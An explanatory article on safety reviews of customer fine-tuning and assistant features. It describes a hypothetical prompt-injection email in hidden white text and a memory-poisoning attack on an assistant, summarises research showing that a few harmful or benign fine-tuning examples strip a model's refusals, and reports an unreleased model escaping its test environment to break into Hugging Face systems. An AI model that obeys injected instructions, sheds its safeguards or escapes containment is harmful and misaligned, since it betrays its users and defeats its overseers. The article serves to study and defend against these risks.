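# Safety review of customer fine-tuning and personal-assistant features before release

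## What customer fine-tuning and assistant features are

Developers usually test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for safety before releasing them to the public. They also sell the models in forms that differ from what they tested. Customer fine-tuning lets a business retrain a model on its own examples. Developers also build models into personal assistants, which remember a person between conversations, access that person's accounts and carry out tasks in them. In a safety review, a developer tests such a feature and decides whether to release it. Both features were part of a 2022 dispute inside OpenAI over its model GPT-4, and both have since gone on sale.

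### From raw text to a chat model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, a program runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next word fragment, or token. The pretrained model has learned a great deal and will continue almost any text, including a bomb recipe. Further training prepares it for conversation. People write good answers or rank the model's own, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. Further training also includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules.

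Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) counts safety training as a form of fine-tuning. A customer who fine-tunes a model is therefore using the same kind of tool that the developer used to train it to refuse, after the developer has finished. The refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned, so there is no separate module that the developer could lock before handing the model on.

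### What a customer uploads and what comes back

The customer starts with a file of examples. The sample file in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* pairs quiz questions about oceans and planets with correct but sarcastic answers, and a model trained on enough of these will be sarcastic about other subjects too. Microsoft accepts as few as ten examples but warns that ten will hardly change anything. It suggests starting with fifty good ones and working up to hundreds or thousands. The customer uploads the file, picks a base model and waits minutes or hours for training to finish. The resulting private version of the model runs on the provider's servers, where the customer can send it requests but never receives the weights. Microsoft charges for hosting by the hour, whether or not anyone uses the model. Google charges one and a half times the base price for requests to a tuned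 model, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

These services usually train a small add-on instead of changing the whole model. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, and Google uses adapters that serve a similar purpose. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows, whose product has the same shape as W. The tuned model then computes with W + BA. Together, A and B contain about 131,000 numbers, less than one percent of the number in W, so the company can keep one copy of the base model and a small add-on for each customer. Despite its size, the add-on can change the model's behaviour a lot.

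In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies the answers. Training raises the probability of each token in an answer, given the question and the preceding tokens. Microsoft also offers a variant that trains the model on preferences between answers.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a way of scoring answers, called a grader. The service has the model produce several answers to each question, runs the grader on them and shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* uses the example of a model that fills in security questionnaires for a fictional company. Half the score depends on whether the model's verdict (yes, no or needs review) matches the reference. The other half comes from a second model, which marks the explanation between 0 and 1. The method builds on answers the model already sometimes gets right, and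 OpenAI warns that a model with a success rate of zero will not improve. The difference between the two methods matters to a reviewer because a file for reinforcement fine-tuning may contain only questions, so screening it for harmful text reveals little about what the grader will reward.

Customer fine-tuning also differs from retraining an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Anyone who downloads the weights can train them on any data without the developer seeing it. When the developer runs the training itself, it can screen the data, test the resulting model and switch it off. According to Li and colleagues, an attacker using such a service can only upload data and look at outputs.

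Cloud companies blur this distinction a little because they also fine-tune open-weight models for customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced the service for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the Chinese model Qwen3 32B. Any check Amazon makes on the data for those models does little to limit misuse, because a customer it turns away can download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

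### A week with an invented assistant

A hypothetical example makes assistant features easier to follow. Rosa runs a small catering business and has just subscribed to an assistant called Juniper.

Persistent memory lets an assistant use facts from earlier conversations without changing the model's weights. On Monday Rosa tells her assistant, Juniper, that she takes no calls before ten and that her daughter is allergic to peanuts. Juniper saves both facts outside the model. When Rosa opens a new conversation on Tuesday, the software retrieves them and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. Google sells developers a memory component called Memory Bank. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, developers can choose which topics it extracts from conversations, set when memories expire and look up how each one has changed.

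Later on Tuesday, Rosa connects her email and calendar. Juniper can now look up when a venue needs the final headcount. From then on, much of what the model reads comes from people other than Rosa, including suppliers, clients and anyone else who has her email address.

On Wednesday she asks for forty folding chairs, and Juniper fills in the rental company's order form. Before paying, it shows her the total and waits for her approval, a step called a confirmation. Someone has to decide which actions need one, because never asking is dangerous, but an assistant that asks about everything is no help. Google's tool for letting a model operate a computer, generally available since 30 October 2026, leaves much of that decision to the developers who build on it. They can set separate policies for actions such as payments or changes to data, and administrators can impose rules for a whole organization.

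On Thursday, an email arrives from a stranger who seems to want a quote for a wedding. It ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading the message to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, can succeed because the model receives Rosa's wishes and the stranger's text as one stream of tokens and has no sure way of telling whose instructions to follow. The hidden text could also have asked for something less noticeable, such as a note that Rosa has approved a new bank account for the chair company. If Juniper stores that note, the stranger has poisoned its memory. The false note would sit among the true ones and cause no trouble until the next chair invoice arrives a month later.

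By the weekend Rosa has switched on background work. On Saturday night, without being asked, Juniper goes through Rosa's inbox, finds that her food hygiene certificate lapses in two weeks and drafts the renewal. OpenAI's always-on assistants, called dots, read a user's connected apps in a similar way, though Reynar (2026) notes in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that they do so with read-only tools. A person who types a request is usually there to see the result, but Rosa is asleep while Juniper works.

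### What an ordinary test covers

Developers look for failures before release by red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. Testers might use a role-play to coax a chatbot into giving weapons advice, or plant an email like Thursday's in a mock inbox. Developers publish the results and the safeguards they added in a safety report on the model or product, called a system card.

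In the standard test of a chat model, the tester runs a list of prompts through one set of weights, each prompt in a fresh conversation, and counts the bad answers. The count estimates how often those weights fail on similar prompts.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights after the testers have finished their work, using data that the developer had not seen or that did not yet exist. Each training job changes the model differently. Microsoft keeps the last three versions from each job ready for use and lets customers tune an already tuned OpenAI model again, so one customer can easily have a dozen variants. Customers can also make a model less safe without meaning to, since Li and colleagues found in experiments that entirely benign training examples can weaken its safety training. The developer can still test each tuned version automatically. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning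 (preview)* describes one automatic check of the data before training and another of the tuned model in simulated conversations. The customer can deploy the model only if it passes the second check.

Assistant features don't change the model's weights, so the earlier test figure still holds for the kind of prompts tested. But Juniper's prompts now combine a request with stored notes, a calendar, forty emails and the results of its own previous steps, and some of that material may come from someone who wants it to fail.

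Errors also last longer when an assistant has memory. A bad answer in a chat does harm when someone believes it, but the next conversation starts without it. A false memory keeps coming back in later conversations until someone finds and deletes it.

Mistakes in actions can also do more harm than mistakes in text. Rosa can ignore a silly sentence, but she may not be able to recover a payment. An assistant that takes fifty actions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong will make about eighteen mistakes a year per user. Confirmations will catch only those that the user is asked about and reads. Unless we know which actions go wrong, it is hard to call that error rate acceptable for an assistant that can move money, though it might be decent for a chatbot.

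A developer can still test these features by fine-tuning its own model on harmful data before any customer does, and by running an assistant through simulated weeks of use. These tests differ from the standard one, so passing that one doesn't show whether a model would pass them.

### What customers can buy in December 2026

Most of the models that customers can fine-tune are older or smaller ones, and OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new users on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it shut out organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Their tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027, so a customer who tunes one of them on the last permitted day will normally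 have about a week to use it.

Developers in the May 2026 forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that the choice of models had already shrunk to GPT-4.1 variants for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, for reinforcement fine-tuning. They also wrote that o4-mini was due to shut down later that year.

Some OpenAI models may stay tunable for longer at Microsoft, which sells them through its own cloud. In February, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) said in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that existing customers could keep fine-tuning both models. In May, Microsoft's list of tunable models also included o4-mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1, four open-weight models and, for reinforcement fine-tuning only, GPT-5. Customers needed to be granted access to fine-tune GPT-5. Microsoft's documentation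 listed it as in "private preview", while a Microsoft round-up from the same month listed it as "gated GA", meaning generally available behind an approval step.

Google made supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. In August it had also offered reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. All of these models are from its faster, cheaper line. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but had not announced tuning for any of them by 23 November.

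Customers could fine-tune Anthropic's models through Amazon, but that option seems to have ended. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku from 2024, and only in the Oregon region. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* says the model reached end of life on 10 September in most regions, including Oregon, and is due to do so in the last region on 27 November. As of August, Amazon's list of models for reinforcement fine-tuning included no Claude models. Unless Amazon has added a newer Claude model since the summer, its customers cannot fine-tune Claude.

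Assistant features, by contrast, are expanding. In April 2026, OpenAI released workspace agents, which Ubergizmo (2026) described as team assistants that continue long tasks while their users are offline. Fried (2026) reported in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* that dots, a rival to Meta's assistant Muse, followed on 29 September for individual Pro subscribers and businesses. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that dots run on GPT-6 Astra. That model is much newer than any on the forum users' list of models OpenAI would still let them fine-tune.

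## Deciding whether a feature needs its own review

In winter 2022, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-4, chief executive Sam Altman told the company's board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

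Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later reported in The New Yorker article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* (2026) that Toner had asked for the documentation after Altman gave his assurance at a December 2022 meeting. They reported that one of the unapproved features let users fine-tune GPT-4 for particular tasks and the other deployed it as a personal assistant.

Hagey reports that one of three enhancements had been approved, while Farrow and Marantz name two features that had not been approved and don't specify how many there were in total. The accounts agree if both describe the same three features, which seems likely. It is harder to judge how serious the lapse was, because "not approved" could mean that the committee had rejected a feature or that it hadn't finished reviewing it. For a chief executive, misremembering a pending decision is a much smaller mistake than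 concealing a rejection.

*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) covers a May 2024 interview in which Toner accused Altman of years of "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company". She also said he had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

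The directors fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Both sides testified about the dispute in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder. Toner said the firing had "no one single cause" and cited concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman said he had not been trying to deceive the directors and felt bad about "the misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial.

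### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up the committee, called the Deployment Safety Board, in 2021. Microsoft (2023) described it in a statement of its safety policies for that year's UK AI safety summit. The companies had agreed on "capability thresholds that act as a trigger to review models" before the models' "first release or downstream deployment".

For each review, teams from both companies wrote up how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks. Their write-up included adversarial tests and, where appropriate, work by outside evaluators. The review also covered what Microsoft called capability discovery, a search for things the model could do that nobody had yet noticed. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately, since a product can have safeguards that the model alone lacks.

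"Downstream deployment" presumably meant putting a model into a further product, such as a personal assistant built on GPT-4. Customer fine-tuning is harder to classify, because the developer releases a service and customers produce the new versions. A capability threshold is also an awkward trigger for reviewing it, because tuning can make a model more willing to help with something harmful without making it more capable. The tuned model could then be less safe than the one the board reviewed without crossing any threshold.

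Microsoft's description gives no figures for the thresholds. It dates from October 2023, ten months after the disputed meeting, so the 2022 rules may have been different or not yet written down. Toner testified that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The approvals dispute at least suggests that people at OpenAI expected the board to rule on individual features, whatever the thresholds were.

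### Microsoft's test in India

The directors learned of a skipped review at around the same time. As Tasha McCauley, another director, left a meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing. Farrow and Marantz reported this in a passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told them the review requirement was "kind of completely ignored".

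Accounts of the test differ on what Microsoft released and on Altman's role. According to the summary of Hagey's excerpt, Microsoft tested GPT-4 and Altman was at fault for not telling the directors. In an earlier post, *OpenAI #12*, thezvi wrote that Altman had allowed the launch. The later post gives a milder and better supported version, which blames "someone at Microsoft" for the test and Altman only for his silence.

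Microsoft also changed its account of the test after Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote about it in June 2024. A company spokesman had denied that the test used GPT-4, but after publication Microsoft acknowledged that its Bing search engine had mixed in results from an early version of the model before the joint board had reviewed it.

TechCrunch reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the India test at the 2026 trial. Campbell did not think the model had posed much of a risk, but she objected to the precedent because, once its models became more powerful, OpenAI would need a review process that people reliably followed. Under cross-examination she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI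 company.

I think the precedent argument is good, though it has a drawback. Someone who skips a review because the model seems harmless is relying on a judgement that the review is meant to check. Campbell could call the risk small partly because the test was already over. But if a company sends every minor change to a senior committee, the committee will soon start skimming. The argument therefore supports following whatever rule exists, but it doesn't establish how much the rule should cover.

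Mowshowitz also suspects the test did lasting damage. The Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became famous for its hostile behaviour, and conversations with it ended up in the training data for later models. He calls a permanent effect on future AI plausible but does not measure it.

### The model that supposedly needed no review

A later dispute was about whether a model needed review at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had excused a new model from the Deployment Safety Board. Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Murati answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer,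 and then made sure the model went through the board.

According to thezvi, Hagey reported that the model was GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could accept much longer inputs. OpenAI announced it in November 2023. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, said at the trial that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review at all. That conflicts with Murati's testimony if both were talking about the same model.

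Murati's version deserves more weight because she testified under oath about something she had done herself, whereas Molo's was an assumption he put to an expert witness. She now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a reason to make OpenAI look bad. But she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust*.

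Molo's witness was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported his view that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion depended on Molo's facts being true.

It isn't obvious that GPT-4 Turbo needed its own review. Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, still wrote that skipping the board in this case would have been "not crazy". One could see the model as a cheaper GPT-4 that needed no second review, or as a new set of weights that nobody had tested. A rule that requires review of a "first release" doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it leaves open whether GPT-4 Turbo was a first release.

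### OpenAI's answer and the verdict

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his firing. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found the old board acted because trust between it and Altman had broken down, not out of concern about product safety or security. The firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

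Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board after the firing, relied on that review in his response to Toner's interview two months later. "We are disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues," he said, and he repeated that the earlier directors' decision was not about product safety.

Taylor's answer and Toner's complaint can both be true. When a director hears that a committee approved three features but finds only one approval in the records, the director has reason to distrust the chief executive, even if all three features are harmless. Toner has denied that a technical advance frightened the directors.

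OpenAI never published a report of the investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale looked into the missing approvals. Farrow and Marantz found that the lack of disclosure shocked many current and former employees. Altman told them he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie".

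OpenAI also called Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined its board in August 2024. He testified that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety and that he had not seen the company put profit first. His testimony covers the period after he joined, so it provides little evidence of what happened in 2022 and 2023.

On 18 May 2026 the jury took under two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether Altman had misdescribed the approvals or whether either feature needed one, because the claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman* reported that the judge had told the lawyers early on, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI."

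### What triggers a review now

Since 2023 the large developers have published rules on when they test for severe risks, and lawmakers have added their own. Most of these rules are written mainly for new models, and they vary in how they treat changes to a model already on sale.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to addressing the 2022 dispute. It covers any significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, and its examples include both kinds of feature that lacked approval in 2022, "enabling finetuning" and "significant new features". But a change counts only if it makes the model's two existing reports, one on dangerous capabilities and one on safeguards, "no longer reasonably applicable", so OpenAI can still decide that the old tests are good enough.

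The same framework covers smaller updates when they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is a strange condition to apply before testing, since the developer has to measure the increase to know it was unexpected. GPT-4 Turbo would have raised this problem. In practice, someone has to run at least a quick test on every update.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company that summarized the announcement, an unreleased model had escaped its test environment in July and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another model, Astra, had reached the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would apply safeguards earlier in development, and that a large increase in the computing power used for training after pretraining would trigger another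 review. The changes on Enterprise DNA's list address danger before release, which the older triggers mostly did not cover. None of them concerns customer fine-tuning or new product features.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved away from triggers of this kind. The May 2025 version required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model could meet that test through either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in method, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with risk reports every three to six months. If it releases a "significantly more capable" model between reports, it must publish a discussion of what has changed.

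Regular reports have an advantage when assistant features are added one at a time. A developer might add memory in March, email access in May and background work in July, and decide each time that the change was too small for a new assessment. A regular report due in August would have to consider all three together.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. A later version of the model needs another assessment if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

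The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but most large Western developers have signed at least its safety chapter. Signatories write a model report that explains why they consider the model's severe risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to think that explanation has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools and changes in how people use the model. If the developer itself makes such a change, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

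The Code also requires developers to write down in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their explanation would no longer hold. I find this the most useful provision. When somebody proposes adding memory, a team that has already written "these results assume that each conversation starts fresh" has most of the answer to whether the feature needs its own review.

Separate European Commission guidelines from the same month cover companies that modify someone else's model. The modifier becomes the legal provider of the new version, with a provider's duties, if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission called this figure indicative and expected few modifications to reach it at the time.

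California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a new report.

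| Rule | Wording of the trigger | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board, as Microsoft described it in 2023 | "capability thresholds", checked before "first release or downstream deployment" | Joint review | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "enabling finetuning, releasing weights, or significant new features", if earlier reports are "no longer reasonably applicable" | New evaluation | OpenAI |
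| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | A "significantly more capable" model than those in the last risk report | Published discussion of the change, besides the regular reports | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Further risk assessment | Google DeepMind |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | The case for accepting the risks is "materially undermined" | Updated model report and assessment | The developer, under the EU AI Office's supervision |
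| EU guidelines on modified models, July 2025 | Compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model" | The modifier becomes the provider | Mostly arithmetic |
| California, SB 53, in force January 2026 | "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" | Published transparency report | The developer, by criteria that large developers must publish |

### Adding memory to a released chatbot

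Suppose a developer released a chatbot in March after a full set of tests and wants to add persistent memory in September without changing the weights. None of these rules mentions memory or clearly requires a new assessment.

The California law probably doesn't apply, because nobody has modified the model. The European rule on modifiers doesn't either, since adding memory uses no training compute. Anthropic's current wording is about more capable models, so a change that only adds memory could probably be left to the next regular risk report. Google DeepMind's wording is harder to apply. An assistant that can work on a project over several weeks can do something new, but much of that ability comes from the software around the model, and the framework is about the model itself.

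OpenAI's rule and the EU Code come closer to requiring a separate review. Memory could well count as a significant new feature under OpenAI's rule, or as a material change in use under the Code. The next step under both is to check whether the old assessment still holds, which depends on how the March safeguards worked.

For example, suppose the developer relied on a filter that checks each conversation separately and blocks it if the user seems to be planning a biological weapon. A user who splits the project into twenty innocent-looking conversations would normally have to carry the results from one to the next by hand. With memory, the assistant can do this, and each conversation may contain too little evidence to trigger the filter. The March report on safeguards would then no longer describe the product. But if the developer already monitored whole accounts, it could reasonably keep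 the report and add a short test of the new feature.

All of this concerns severe harm. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The California law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. A poisoned note that sends Rosa's chair payment to a thief is far below either level, and so is most of the harm that memory is likely to cause.

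A developer can therefore comply with every rule in the table without testing memory for the problems its customers will have. Those tests depend on the developer's ordinary product review. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI has a panel, led by Kolter, that can halt a release over broader concerns, including a chatbot that harms people's mental health. But staff still need a way to decide which features to send to the panel.

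### Opening fine-tuning on a released model

The case for a new assessment is much stronger if the developer leaves the chatbot unchanged but lets customers fine-tune the model behind it. OpenAI's framework explicitly mentions this kind of change, and the EU Code gives further training as an example of what can undermine an earlier assessment.

The developer could still argue that its old tests cover part of the risk. Before release, many developers test for dangerous capabilities on a version of the model without safety training, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required this. If that version could not give useful help with a biological weapon, removing the refusals through fine-tuning is unlikely to make the released model much more dangerous in that respect. Customers might still train new capabilities into it, and a developer can estimate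 that risk by first training its own model to be as dangerous as possible.

The argument works less well for safeguards. If the safeguards in the March report depended on the model's refusals, and customers can now weaken those refusals, the developer needs new evidence. Screening uploaded data and filtering the tuned model's answers might be enough, but these protections weren't in the report, and somebody has to test them. I doubt an unchanged safeguards report could remain "reasonably applicable" unless it never relied on refusals.

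Rules based on capability or compute are a poor guide to customer fine-tuning. Suppose a customer uploads 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each and the service trains on the file three times, for a total of 7.5 million tokens. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, at roughly the same compute per token, the job used less than a millionth of the original compute. The customer would need about 440,000 times as much training to reach the European threshold of one third, so almost no customer of a fine-tuning service will become a provider under that rule. Compute is also a poor measure of safety, because fine-tuning on small and entirely benign files can weaken a model's refusals.

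The California law is less clear. The developer runs the training and makes the tuned model available to the customer, so it has arguably deployed a modified version. The developer's own published criteria determine whether the modification is substantial. The law may not cover these services at all, because developers mostly offer fine-tuning for their smaller models, whose training may have used fewer than 10^26 operations.

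A developer also has to decide whether to review the service or each customer's model. None of the rules in the table clearly requires a full assessment of every tuned model, and a developer with thousands of customers could not carry out that many. The workable choice is to review the service once, before launch, and leave the tuned models to an automatic check like Microsoft's. As part of that review, the developer has to find out how many unsafe models the check would miss.

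## How fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training

Fine-tuning a model on a harmless task, such as summarizing chats or writing database queries, can make it stop refusing harmful requests. Researchers have measured this since 2023 in both OpenAI's models and open-weight ones. It happens largely because of what supervised fine-tuning optimizes.

### What the training rewards

Call the released model's weights θ. The customer uploads a set of examples, each with a standing instruction s, a user's message u and the answer a that the customer wants. Training then looks for the change Δ to the weights that minimizes this quantity, called the loss:

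L(Δ) = − Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δ)

The sum runs over all the examples, and p is the probability that the changed model assigns to the customer's answer. Because a model writes one token at a time, p is a product of token probabilities. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a total probability of 0.09 and adds about 2.4 to the loss. Raising the middle probability to 0.8 reduces that to about 1.0, so training adjusts the weights to increase it.

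The fine-tuning loss depends only on the examples in the customer's file. Two changes to the weights that give the customer's answers the same probabilities therefore have the same loss, even if one keeps every refusal and the other removes them all. When refusals survive, it is because training starts from the safe weights and doesn't move them very far.

The examples also tend to favor answering over refusing. A catering firm's file will be full of questions with helpful answers and have hardly any refusals, so a change that makes the model more willing to answer anything may lower the loss a little. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) states the objective in this form and suggests that safety might suffer because the model forgets its earlier training or because being helpful conflicts with being harmless.

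Low-rank adaptation keeps the same objective but restricts Δ to the small add-on BA. If B has 16 columns, the add-on can change a layer's output along at most 16 directions. Refusals seem to depend on very few directions, so this limit probably does little to protect them.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used Fisher information to measure how strongly a small change in the weights alters the probability of a given answer. The most sensitive direction in each block of weights accounted for about half of the measured sensitivity for refusals and about a quarter for answers to science questions. In their experiments, low-rank adaptation reduced the early loss of safety, but this protection weakened as the training file grew.

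### The first few words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. A version of Meta's Llama-2-7B with no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a list of harmful instructions. When the researchers made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, because the model had learned from ordinary text how a sentence like that usually continues.

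Safety training can therefore score well even if it changes little beyond the opening of a model's answers. The researchers compared the model before safety training with the safety-trained chat version, token by token, on harmful answers. The two differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version produced a harmful answer 42.1% of the time.

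Fine-tuning can easily remove refusals because a safe model gives the opening words of a harmful answer a very low probability. Training on such answers therefore produces its largest losses, and its largest corrections, at those words. In a run with 100 harmful examples, a chat model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six.

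Guo and colleagues examined a model's internal activity after training it on 100 harmless examples. The signal for refusing a harmful request still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended up higher. Swapping internal activity between the safe and the tuned model showed that the final layer had the most influence on which signal was stronger. Starting the tuned model's answers with a fixed refusal halved the rate of harmful answers without changing its weights.

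Both groups worked with small models. In the 2026 analysis, the researchers safety-trained the model on their own dataset, Align-10k, whose name suggests about ten thousand examples. A commercial developer presumably uses far more. The depth of safety training also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the safety examples in stages nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100, compared with a standard method.

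### Ten harmful examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo

In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of the strongest models the public could fine-tune. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune it on 10, 50 or 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers, going through each set five times. They then tested it on 330 other harmful instructions from 11 categories that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only those that scored 5.

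The original model reached that score on 1.8% of the instructions. After training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, it did so on 88.8%. Using 100 examples raised the figure only to 91.8%. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the training had made the model more likely to comply in general.

A second set of ten examples contained nothing toxic but trained the model to put obedience first. After ten passes through these examples, the share of harmful responses rose from zero to 87.3%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the examples.

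The team told OpenAI about the results before publishing them. OpenAI has since changed its safeguards, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, so the twenty-cent price is a poor guide to what the same thing would cost on a current service. But the mechanism does not depend on that model, and later experiments found the same weakness in newer ones.

### Harmless data

The same team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. One pass through the data raised the number of harmful answers from about 18 of 330 (5.5%) to about 105 (31.8%). Deliberate attacks reduced safety much more, but a customer training on ordinary data has no warning of the loss. Safety consistently fell more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so an average over all categories can hide the worst results.

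*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the harmless-data experiment on newer models, including GPT-4.1. The table gives selected results. The groups did not all judge answers the same way, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Tests by | Model | Harmless training data | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Everyday instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
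| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Chat summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-1.1-7B | Chat summaries | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | Chat summaries | 1.5% | 30.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | School maths | 1.5% | 7.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4.1 | Database queries | 0.0% | 12.4% |

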